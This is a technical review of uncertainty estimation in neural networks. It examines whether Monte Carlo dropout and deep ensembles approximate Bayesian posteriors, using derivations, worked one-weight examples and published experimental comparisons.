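Monte Carlo dropout replaces the normal distribution with a cruder one, in which each weight is either at its trained value or at zero. Dropout began in 2012 as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. On every training pass, the software picks units at random, often half of them, and sets their outputs to zero, so that no unit comes to depend on another particular unit being active. At test time, the network normally keeps all its units and rescales their outputs to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps dropping units at random, passes the same input through the network many times, and takes the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. It works without retraining on any network already trained with dropout, which largely explains its popularity.

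### From training trick to approximate posterior

The Bayesian reading comes from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), which argues that dropout training is variational inference. It presents the underlying model as a deep Gaussian process, a stack of distributions over functions. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) gives a simpler version of the argument that starts from an ordinary Bayesian neural network. Below, $k$ is the probability of keeping a unit.

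1. The model gives every weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/l^2$, and assumes that each target equals the network's output plus normal noise of variance $1/\tau$.
2. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights that leave it to zero. A random mask on the units is therefore a random draw of the weights, $W = \mathrm{diag}(z)\,M$, where each entry of $z$ is 1 with probability $k$ and 0 otherwise. This defines the approximating distribution $q$, and the matrix $M$ is its only adjustable part.
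3. In the variational objective, one fresh mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the expected negative log-likelihood. The KL divergence of $q$ from the prior is approximately $\tfrac{kl^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$ plus terms that don't involve $M$, because a weight has its trained value with probability $k$ and costs nothing when it is zero.
4. Dividing everything by $\tau N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, gives

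$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \tfrac12\big(y_n - f(x_n; \mathrm{diag}(z_n)M)\big)^2 + \frac{k\,l^2}{2\tau N}\lVert M\rVert^2.$$

This is the usual dropout loss with a penalty $\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2$ on large weights, provided that $\lambda = kl^2/(2\tau N)$. The loss must also be a scaled negative log-likelihood, and either the layers must be wide or the prior must be restricted to a finite grid of values, since the KL formula is only approximate otherwise. Under these conditions, the weights found by dropout training are also the best variational parameters. Gal concludes that "a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian NN". The predictive variance is the sample variance across passes plus the noise variance $1/\tau$.

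The condition on $\lambda$ is easy to break. With $l = \tau = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and 10,000 examples, $\lambda$ should be 0.000025. If an engineer then collects another 10,000 examples and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, the equation holds only if the prior variance is halved or the noise variance is doubled. A prior that narrows whenever the data set grows was not fixed in advance, because it depends on the number of examples.

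### A spread that ignores the amount of data

Apply dropout to the running example (prior $N(0,1)$, noise variance 1, every reading equal to 1). The network is a single weight $w$, kept with probability 0.5, and for now there is no penalty. The average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(1-w)^2 + \tfrac12,$$

which is lowest at $w = 1$. The output is then 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. The number of readings doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation, so the variance is 0.25 after one reading and after a million. By then the exact posterior variance is about 0.000001.

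Osband and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. For any network, loss and penalty, and a fixed dropout rate, suppose training finds the weights that minimise the loss averaged over the data and the masks, plus the penalty. Then duplicating the data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because copying every example doesn't change the average. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and real data sets rarely consist of copies. But an exact posterior would narrow, because the likelihood treats each copy as an independent observation.

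The spread also depends on the size of the mean, which it shouldn't. In their appendix, they estimate one number with $d$ units whose outputs add up, and find that the standard deviation always equals the mean times $\sqrt{(1-k)/(dk)}$. With one unit, readings of 0 would give a variance of 0 after a single observation, while readings of 10 would give a variance of 25 after any number of observations. The exact posterior variance, for a given number of observations, is the same in both cases.

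Adding units shrinks the spread without making it more informative. With a hundred units, no penalty and readings of 1, dropout gives a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.0098. This is almost exactly the true posterior after ninety-nine readings, but dropout gives the same result after a single reading.

This matters for an agent that explores by Thompson sampling, where it draws one sample from its beliefs and takes the action that looks best under it. Suppose one action pays off with probability 0.5 and another with a slightly higher probability, and the agent uses ten units to estimate each. In about one draw in a thousand, the mask switches off all ten units for the better action, and the agent then picks the worse one at least half the time. This never becomes rarer, so the agent's total loss grows in proportion to the number of choices, whereas with a reasonable posterior it grows roughly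 with the logarithm of that number. The loss is small in this example, but Osband and colleagues also saw poor exploration in neural networks. In a task where only one sequence of moves earns a reward, dropout didn't scale to long sequences even after they tuned its rate and how often it drew new masks.

### Can dropout learn from more data?

One reply from defenders of dropout is that the lemma keeps the penalty fixed, while the published derivation divides it by $N$, so duplicating the data does change the solution. In the running example, the derived penalty gives a fitted weight of $n/(n+1)$ after $n$ readings, which is 0.5 after one reading and 0.9 after nine. The output variance is a quarter of the squared weight, so it *rises* from 0.0625 to 0.2025 and approaches 0.25 with more readings. The reply is right about the lemma, but the output distribution still doesn't concentrate as data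 accumulate.

| Readings | Exact posterior variance | Dropout, no penalty | Dropout, derived penalty | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0615 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.0136 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.245 | about $5 \times 10^{-22}$ |

A second reply is that a single weight is an unfair test, because a deep network can learn to be insensitive to the masks. Gal points out that enough further layers can turn a fixed amount of randomness in one layer into any predictive variance. For example, suppose ten units each output 1 when kept, and the next layer computes the smaller of their sum and 1. The result is 1 unless the mask removes all ten, so its variance is only about 0.001.

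Training pushes networks toward lower variance across masks at the training points, because the expected squared error there is the squared error of the average output plus that variance. Dropout predictions can therefore be less uncertain at training inputs than elsewhere. The theorem on uncertainty between clusters limits this for networks with one hidden layer. But when the loss is an average, the pressure to reduce the variance is the same for one copy of the data as for a million. More data changes the balance only through the shrinking penalty, and this argument doesn't show that the resulting variance follows the posterior's.

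The most substantial reply is to learn the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) concede in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed rate is a kind of degeneracy, since the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which worsens the fit. They replace the on/off masks with continuous values that are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. The KL divergence contains an entropy term that pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger layers, while the likelihood pulls it towards zero as data accumulate.

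They tested this on points from a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty fell as well. On nine standard regression data sets, the learned rates did about as well as hand-tuned ones. When four methods were ranked by test log-likelihood, dropout with learned rates had an average rank of 2.44, against 2.56 for hand-tuned dropout.

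So dropout with a learned rate concentrates, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the running example, Gal's objective for linear models makes the log-odds of keeping the weight equal to $n^2/(2(n+1))$. The rate therefore falls exponentially, and after ninety-nine readings almost no uncertainty remains, when the variance should be 0.01. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee about its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference. A rate that scores better on the objective doesn't always predict better either. When Gal compared fixed rates under different assumed noise levels, the lower bound on the evidence mostly tracked the test log-likelihood, but at the highest noise level it was higher for a rate of 0.5 than for no dropout, even though 0.5 predicted worse.

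### Is there a posterior to approximate?

The most detailed mathematical criticism comes from Jiri Hron, Alexander Matthews and Ghahramani (2018). In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, they examined whether the variational argument is well defined and found different problems in two versions of the method. Ghahramani had also worked on the original derivation, and Hron on concrete dropout.

The first concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit by a random number centred on 1 instead of switching it on or off. Its Bayesian derivation, from 2015, uses a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, chosen so that the KL term doesn't pull the weights towards zero. This prior is improper because its total mass is infinite. The interval from 0.1 to 1 has the same mass as the interval from 0.01 to 0.1, and so on towards zero. Some improper priors still give proper posteriors, but this one does so only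 if the likelihood rules out a weight of zero. In the running example, the likelihood at zero is proportional to $e^{-n/2}$, which is tiny after many readings but never zero, so the posterior has infinite mass near zero and cannot be normalised. The same happens in standard networks. An earlier note by the same researchers, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), makes the same point.

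Cutting the prior off near zero and at large values gives a proper posterior, but that posterior depends on the cut-offs. Hron and colleagues show that for a one-weight classifier trained on a single example, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity as the cut-offs widen, depending on how fast each one moves. They conclude that Gaussian dropout with this prior is a form of penalised maximum likelihood. It can still predict well, because the penalty is well behaved even though the posterior does not exist.

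Ordinary on/off dropout uses a normal prior, so its posterior is proper. But its approximating distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, such as 0 and $w$, to which a normal distribution gives probability zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined or, by a common convention, infinite. Gal and Ghahramani knew this and replaced each point with a very narrow normal distribution. Each tenfold narrowing, though, adds about 2.3 nats per weight to the divergence, so the objective has no finite limit as the width goes to zero. Gal's alternative was a discrete prior on a fine grid.

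The repair by Hron and colleagues is to subtract a term that grows as the points sharpen but doesn't depend on where they are. They prove that both of Gal's constructions then converge to the same quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right],$$

in which $q$ is a probability and $p$ a density. They call it the quasi-KL divergence. For one weight with an $N(0,1)$ prior it equals $\tfrac{k}{2}w^2 - H(k)$ plus a constant, where $H(k)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $k$. The first part is the familiar weight penalty, and the second is the entropy term in concrete dropout.

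Dropout training therefore has a well-defined objective with a clear relation to a prior and a likelihood. But this objective no longer bounds the evidence $\log p(D)$, so maximising it over the prior's width can favour priors that suit dropout rather than priors that explain the data. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users have to tune such settings on held-out examples. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation of the posterior. It does not in the running example, where the third column of dropout variances comes from minimising this divergence over both the weight and the rate.

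### A regression with 1,024 point masses

Le Folgoc and colleagues tested the approximation on a problem whose exact posterior has a closed form, because the model is linear in its weights. The model is a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps with unknown weights. They drew the true weights from the prior $N(0,1)$ and added noise of standard deviation 0.25 to the observations.

Dropout can keep or remove each of the ten weights, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible functions. None of them is the true function, so dropout gives it probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field normal approximation and 0.8 to 4.2 for normal approximations that allow some correlation.

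Giving the true weights zero probability is not a serious flaw by itself. A finite set of exact posterior samples would also miss them, as would a deep ensemble, yet the average predictions of either can be excellent. The location of dropout's 1,024 points matters more. One point is the fitted set of weights, and the others are copies of it with some weights set to zero. At a dropout rate of one half, a typical sample lacks five of the ten bumps. Dropout's predictions therefore vary most where the fitted bumps are tall and least where the function is close to zero, regardless of how many observations are nearby. Drawing more dropout samples only repeats these points, whereas drawing more exact posterior samples would approximate the posterior more closely.

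Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest interpreting dropout as inference in a modified model, in which every weight has an on/off switch with a fixed prior probability of being on. Training finds a single best value for each weight, and prediction draws the switches from their prior without updating it on the data. In the running example with $w = 1$, nine readings of 1 favour "on" over "off" by a factor of $e^{4.5} \approx 90$. If the prior probability of "on" is 0.5, the posterior probability is 0.989, but standard dropout still uses 0.5.

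This reading also explains why the learned rate converges so quickly. For a single weight, learning the rate means updating the belief about its switch, and a belief about which of two distinct values is correct settles exponentially fast. The inference about the switch is reasonable, but it no longer represents uncertainty about the weight's size, which was the original question. The match is looser in a real network because concrete dropout learns one rate for a whole layer. Gal considered a similar possibility, that the rate belongs to the model rather than to the approximation, and showed that dropout's structure resembles a good approximation under a prior that makes some weights exactly zero. If that prior is the intended one, dropout has a better claim to be called Bayesian, though the data should still update the switches.

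### The 2026 comparison

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The target was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, on inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and noise with standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

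All three methods fitted the function better as the data increased. The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow 95% intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. With the larger noise, they were wider but still nearly uniform.

In a two-dimensional version, the training data came from outside a circle, and the function oscillated inside it. The Gaussian process used 500 points and a larger dropout network used 10,000 to reach a similar fit outside the circle. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased inside the circle, while the dropout network made large errors there with the same variance as elsewhere.

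Djupskås and colleagues also retrained the one-dimensional dropout network from different random starts. In four runs, its mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, and over 100 runs it averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The runs' predictions differed most where data were scarce, so pooling them gave wider intervals in the gap, closer to those of the Bayesian methods. Without dropout, the pooled intervals were even closer to the Bayesian ones, which suggests that the useful uncertainty came from the random starts.

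Two features of the experiment limit how far its result generalises. The sampled network used a smooth activation function and the dropout network used $\max(0, z)$, so the benchmark isn't the posterior of the same network. The dropout rate and the weight penalty also stayed fixed as the data grew, contrary to the published derivation and to concrete dropout. Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method. But Foong and colleagues found the same overconfidence in gaps in the data when they compared dropout with exact inference, so the choice of benchmark is unlikely to be the only cause.

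Monte Carlo dropout had looked better in Gal and Ghahramani's original demonstration. They trained networks of up to five hidden layers on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated into later years. Standard dropout confidently predicted a senseless value far from the data. Monte Carlo dropout was wrong too, but its uncertainty grew with distance when the network used $\max(0, z)$ units. It didn't keep growing with units whose output is bounded. Part of the growth does not depend on where the data are. If the network is a line through the origin with one weight, kept half the time, the standard deviation is half the fitted prediction at every input, so it grows wherever the prediction does.

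### What remains without the label

Researchers still describe Monte Carlo dropout as Bayesian despite these objections. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* presents dropout with a weight penalty as implicit variational inference. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, calls it an approximation but warns that the masks don't explore the parameter space well enough to represent the posterior. The derivation supports describing the training objective as variational inference, and the experiments support the textbook's warning about the result.

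Whether or not dropout is Bayesian, it is a good regulariser, and averaging over masks can improve predictions a little. When Gal, Hron and Kendall labelled the objects in road scenes pixel by pixel, training with hand-tuned dropout raised the overlap with the correct labels from 65.8% to 67.1%, and averaging over masks at test time raised it to 67.2%. With learned dropout rates, the overlap was 67.2% without averaging and 67.4% with it. Most of the gain came from training. The learned rates also improved calibration.

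Dropout can also help an agent plan. Gal used it in a learned model of a cart and pendulum, and the controller usually balanced the pendulum within 20 to 25 trials. A Gaussian process needed six or seven. He estimated from published results that two other deep-learning methods needed roughly 400 and 2,500. Those methods differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't isolate what dropout contributed.

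The spread across masks measures how much a prediction depends on which units are present. This spread can correlate with error, which an engineer can check on labelled examples. Gal acknowledges that the raw values are uncalibrated and recommends comparing them with those on a validation set. A standard deviation of 5 is a warning if nearly all validation cases fall between 0.2 and 2, but not if they fall between 10 and 15. Used this way, the spread is an easily computed score for deciding which familiar-looking cases a person should review, and it serves a similar purpose in some preference models. The spread is a poor basis for deciding whether a system has seen enough data to act alone, because it can stay the same or grow as data accumulates.

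## Deep ensembles

Every dropout mask defines a smaller network, so averaging over masks averages many networks that share weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found this ensemble view of dropout more plausible than the Bayesian one, at least when the dropout rate is not tuned on the data, so they tried averaging separately trained networks.

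1. Create several copies of one network, each with its own random starting weights. Five is the default.
2. Train each copy on the whole training set, shuffled in its own order. The loss should reward honest probabilities, as the negative log-likelihood does.
3. Average the copies' predicted probabilities with equal weights.

For numerical targets, each member predicts a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the software summarises the average of these distributions as one normal distribution. If two members predict $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, the summary is $N(1,2)$. One unit of that variance is the noise both members predict, and the other comes from their disagreement about the mean.

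Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement and equal in size to the training set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Random initial weights and random data ordering were enough to make the members differ. On the benchmarks they tried, the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian networks. The researchers presented the method as an alternative to such networks and hoped it would attract interest to "non-Bayesian approaches".

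### Retraining as numerical integration

Wilson and Izmailov think this framing is a mistake. A Bayesian prediction is an integral over weights, but in practice an engineer can evaluate only a few settings of them. Networks from the same basin of low loss make very similar predictions, so a second network from that basin adds little to the estimate of the integral, while one from a new basin adds a lot. Retraining from a new random start usually leads to a low-loss point in a new basin. It is therefore a good way to choose which weights to use in estimating the integral, whether or not it was designed for that purpose.

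By this argument, the members don't have to be samples from the posterior, and with so few members, exact samples may even be worse. In the earlier example, where two equally probable regions disagree about "cat", ten exact posterior samples split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. A seven-to-three split gives "cat" a probability of 0.66 or 0.34, whereas one network from each region would give the correct 0.5.

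"Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" (2020) compared deep ensembles and a variational approximation with a reference on a small regression problem. The reference was ten Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains of 500 samples each. Adding networks to the ensemble, up to fifty, kept bringing its predictions closer to the reference, while drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly helped. "What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" (2021) used a much larger Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run as its reference and also found that deep ensembles came closer to it than variational inference did.

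The weakest premise concerns the weighting. A Bayesian average weights each basin by its posterior probability, whereas an ensemble weights all its members equally. Wilson and Izmailov reply that separate training runs reach very similar losses, in places where the posterior has a similar shape, so the right weights would be nearly equal. But even small differences in loss or shape can make the weights very unequal. If one network's average loss on 50,000 images is lower by just 0.001, its log-likelihood is higher by 50 nats, which makes its posterior density about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as large. If one basin is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times as large.

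Weighting the networks equally may not change the predictions much. When there are very many basins and their weights have little to do with what the networks in them predict, an equal average of a few networks can still be close to the weighted average. Whether it is close has to be tested empirically, and similar training losses aren't enough to show it.

### Averaging models or combining them

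Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished ensembles from Bayesian averaging for a reason they took from a note by Tom Minka. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the models is right and spreads weight across several only while the data leave doubt about which one it is. Combining models, as an ensemble does, builds a richer model out of several and can do better when none of them is right.

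Suppose that one model gives heads a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and the coin is fair. A hundred tosses might well produce 55 heads. The likelihood then favours the second model by $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the Bayesian average predicts heads with probability 0.8. Weighting the two models equally gives the correct probability, 0.5. More tosses typically don't improve the Bayesian average.

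Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's distinction but put deep ensembles on the Bayesian side of it. Each member learns to fit the data alone, and nothing in training looks for members that work well together. As data accumulate and the posterior collapses onto one model, they argue, so does the ensemble. (Dropout's masks don't collapse this way, which they find ironic, given how often people call dropout Bayesian.)

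Their answer is convincing if training reliably finds solutions that the data support about equally. If gradient descent sometimes got stuck at 0.2 and sometimes at 0.8, an ensemble would still weight both equally after a million tosses. That would be model combination, and it would even help here. So whether a deep ensemble averages models or combines them depends partly on the loss surface.

### When every member gives the same answer

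In the running example (prior $N(0,1)$, noise variance 1, one reading of 1), each member of an ensemble minimises

$$\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2 + \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

This loss has a single minimum, at 0.5, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Every ensemble member therefore ends at 0.5, so the variance across members is 0 however many there are, whereas the posterior variance is 0.5. This makes the ensemble as overconfident as a single trained model.

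Wilson and Izmailov concede that deep ensembles often make no sense for a posterior with one peak, but they argue that neural networks have far more peaks than anyone will ever find by retraining. They also concede that an ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior as it gains members, but point out that Gaussian approximations don't converge with more samples either. Both replies are fair, but in this example the Laplace approximation, an ordinary Bayesian method, gives the exact posterior and an ensemble does not.

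The method of Osband and colleagues, described earlier, fixes this failure by adding noise to each member's reading and pulling the member towards its own draw from the prior instead of towards zero. For example, a member with a noisy reading of 1.3 and a prior draw of −0.7 ends at 0.3, halfway between them. The members' distribution is then the exact posterior, $N(0.5, 0.5)$.

Both disturbances are necessary, and how much each contributes depends on the amount of data.

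| Disturbance | Variance, 1 reading | 9 readings | 99 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise on the readings | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Pull towards a prior draw | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Both (exact posterior) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

When data is plentiful, nearly all the spread comes from the noise, so an ensemble without prior draws would look fine. But a neural network at an input far from its training data is closer to the case of having no data, where all the spread comes from the prior draws.

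### Random prior functions

For networks, Osband and colleagues prefer another form of the recipe. Each member is the sum of two networks. One, which they call the prior function, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts the other so that the sum fits the noisy data. In the running example, if the prior function is −0.7 and the noisy reading is 1.3, the trainable network's target is 2. The penalty pulls its output halfway back to zero, to 1, so the sum is again 0.3.

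The two forms are equivalent in a linear model but not in a network, and the version with prior functions did significantly better in their reinforcement-learning experiments. They suggest that it makes more sense to state a prior belief about a network's few outputs than about its many weights. A separate prior function also means that the starting weights can be chosen to make optimisation work, without having to express the prior as well.

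At the training inputs, each member's trainable network learns to cancel its prior function, so the members agree. Elsewhere, the network cancels the prior function only as far as it generalises from the training data, so the members differ.

If an agent has tried a few actions and never received a reward, the members of a plain ensemble may all learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including for untried actions, so the agent has no reason to try them. With random prior functions, some members will probably predict a positive reward for an untried action. The agent picks one member at random for each episode and acts on its predictions, so it eventually tries that action and observes the reward.

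A random prior function is a prior in the proper sense, because the designer draws it before seeing the data and doesn't change it afterwards. But beyond linear models with Gaussian noise, the sums of these fixed functions and the trained networks aren't guaranteed to be samples from a posterior.

### Infinitely wide networks

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the guarantee to infinitely wide neural networks. As a network's layers grow wider, training with small steps under a suitable scaling changes each weight less. In the limit, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the random starting weights. One can then calculate the distribution of trained networks over random starts, which is a Gaussian process for squared error. Earlier work had found that this process isn't the posterior for any Gaussian-process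 prior.

The two-weight model used earlier can show why. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 + w_2$ at a training input and $w_1 - w_2$ at a new input, and the single, noiseless training target is 1. Let $w_1$ stand for the last layer and $w_2$ for all earlier layers. In the linear approximation, the random starting output comes entirely from the last-layer term, while the earlier-layer term starts at zero and changes only during training. So $w_1$ starts at a draw from $N(0,1)$ and $w_2$ starts at 0.

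Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. Their difference never changes, so its variance across ensemble members stays at 1. If both weights have the prior $N(0,1)$, the exact posterior variance of the difference is 2, and the ensemble omits the half that comes from $w_2$.

He and colleagues restore the missing half of the variance by adding a fixed random function, built from the network's gradients, to each member. In this example, that gives $w_2$ a random offset drawn from $N(0,1)$, so the difference has variance 2. In an infinitely wide network trained with squared error, every modified member is an exact sample from a Gaussian-process posterior, and the modification takes very little extra computation. When the targets contain noise, the method also uses Osband and colleagues' noisy copies of the targets.

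The result depends on the choice of prior. Another natural prior is the distribution of randomly initialised networks, which in the infinite-width limit gives the Gaussian process used earlier to judge variational methods. In the example, that prior fixes $w_2$ at 0. The data then force $w_1$ to be 1, so the difference has no variance. He and colleagues prove more generally that, for wide networks, a plain ensemble is at least as uncertain as the posterior under this prior and at most as uncertain as the posterior under theirs. So one can't call a plain ensemble overconfident or underconfident without saying which prior it should have used.

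One test used twenty data points in two clusters and networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. The modified ensemble matched the exact Gaussian-process answer, including its uncertainty away from the data, where the plain ensemble was more confident. Another test used flight delays, with the first 700,000 flights of 2008 for training and later flights for testing. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones on flights soon after the training period, but better as the gap grew.

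For networks trained on handwritten digits, the modification raised the error on ordinary test images by about 0.2 percentage points. It also made the networks much less confident on images of letters. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.6, on digits and letters together, it cut the error by more than 15 points. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it made no clear difference.

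A network in the infinite-width limit doesn't learn new features, but most practical networks do, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. This difference may explain the CIFAR-10 result, though a poor choice of prior could too, and one comparison isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Repulsion between members

Another remedy for members that agree too much is to push them apart during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, change the update for member $i$ to

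$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \varepsilon\left[\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(w_i)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the members themselves. The software estimates $\rho$ by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, around each member. The first term is ordinary training with a penalty from the prior. The second moves each member away from places where the others are crowded.

In the running example, suppose the ensemble has infinitely many members with distribution $N(0.5, v)$. Training pulls a member at $\theta$ towards 0.5 with strength $|\theta - 0.5|/0.5$, and crowding pushes it away with strength $|\theta - 0.5|/v$. The two forces balance when $v = 0.5$, which is the posterior variance. D'Angelo and Fortuin derive the same result in general. When $\rho$ is exact, these updates perform steepest descent on the KL divergence from the members' distribution to the posterior.

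The word "Bayesian" in the paper's title therefore refers to the limit of infinitely many members with an exact density estimate. If each bump has variance 0.25, the estimated density is wider than the real one, so the push is too weak and even infinitely many members settle at a variance of 0.25. Two members with the same bumps settle at about 0.13 and 0.87, and their variance of 0.14 is better than 0 but still far from 0.5.

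Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its function, so ensemble members whose weights are pushed apart may still make identical predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried pushing apart the members' outputs on batches of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression with two clusters of data, plain ensembles and ensembles with repelling weights were both overconfident between the clusters. Ensembles with repelling outputs gave predictions very close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

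The results on images are less clear. The table compares plain ensembles with one version of each kind of repulsion. Detection scores measure how well the entropy of the predictions separates unfamiliar images from ordinary test images, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for Fashion-MNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10.

| Ensemble | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Detection | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detection |
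|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.12% | 0.958 | 85.55% | 0.843 |
| Repelling weights | 91.24% | 0.960 | 85.90% | 0.838 |
| Repelling outputs | 91.26% | 0.971 | 84.89% | 0.791 |

On CIFAR-10, repelling the outputs lowered accuracy and made detection clearly worse. When images were scored by the members' disagreement instead of by entropy, the repulsive ensemble was better at detection than the plain one (0.758 against 0.736), but the plain ensemble with entropy scored higher than both. Researchers have since tried repulsion in other spaces. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists versions that repel the members' internal features or their gradients with respect to the input.

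### Where plain ensembles end up

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, place these methods in the generalised Bayesian framework described earlier. They look for the distribution $Q$ over weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(w)\,dQ(w) + \lambda\,D(Q, P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution such as the prior, and $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from it. The Bayesian posterior is the special case with the negative log-likelihood, the KL divergence and $\lambda = 1$. Training many independent networks from random starts corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, where nothing keeps $Q$ spread out.

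Wild and colleagues prove that, if the loss has separate local minima, the share of deep ensemble members that reach each minimum equals the probability that a random start lies in the region from which gradient descent leads there. For example, if starts come from $N(0,1)$ and the boundary between two such regions is at 0.5, about 69% of members will end in the left minimum and 31% in the right. If new data make the right minimum much deeper without moving the boundary, these shares stay the same, but the posterior shifts almost entirely to the right. They conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

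This refutes the description of an ensemble as an average with posterior weights, which Wilson and Izmailov also use. Their integration argument still holds, because it requires only that the members give a good estimate of the integral, not that they be posterior samples. But the theorem makes the weighting problem precise. The proportions depend on how the engineer initialises the networks, and nobody chooses an initialisation to express a belief.

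In theory, adding the right amount of random noise to each member's training steps, as Langevin sampling does, makes the distribution of the members' final parameters converge to the posterior as training time grows. Wild and colleagues also constructed a version with both noise and repulsion, which converges to the minimum of a slightly different objective.

In practice, they found little benefit from adding noise or repulsion. On eight regression data sets, the plain ensemble had the best average log-likelihood on three, the noisy one on three and the one with noise and repulsion on two. They attribute this to having few ensemble members and many minima. In their example, which trains twenty members on a loss with 2,000 equally deep minima, sixteen members ended up alone in a minimum with each of the three methods. A member alone in a minimum has no neighbour to repel it, and the noise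 only moves it around within that minimum. It would eventually leave, but not within any practical training time.

Wilson and Izmailov also assume this situation, where it is hard to tell the correct method from the incorrect one by test scores. The difference should show up when a few basins dominate or when the uncertainty inside a basin matters.

### A prior that is its own posterior

Wild and colleagues compare ensembles with the posterior from a prior fixed in advance. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) instead use empirical Bayes, which means they choose the prior using the data, and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average and that other Bayesian neural networks are only approximate.

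Their theorem concerns the variational objective from earlier, maximised over the prior $\pi$ as well as the approximating distribution $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

It has three assumptions. First, some setting of the weights achieves the highest possible likelihood, and that likelihood is positive. Second, the prior can be any distribution. Third, the family for $q$ contains the posterior that results from the best prior.

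The first term can't exceed the highest log-likelihood, and the KL divergence can't be less than zero, so the objective is at its maximum exactly when $q$ puts all its probability on maximum-likelihood weights and $\pi$ equals $q$. If every ensemble member has reached the maximum likelihood, setting both $q$ and $\pi$ to an equal mixture of the members meets these conditions. The likelihood is the same at every member, so the posterior under this prior equals the prior, and averaging the members' predictions gives the exact posterior predictive distribution.

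The mathematics is right, but the conditions are too easy to meet. A single maximum-likelihood network satisfies them, as do five identical copies of it, or a mixture that gives one such network 99% of the weight and another 1%. All of these maximize the objective, so the theorem can't explain why ensemble members should differ, or why five different networks predict better than one.

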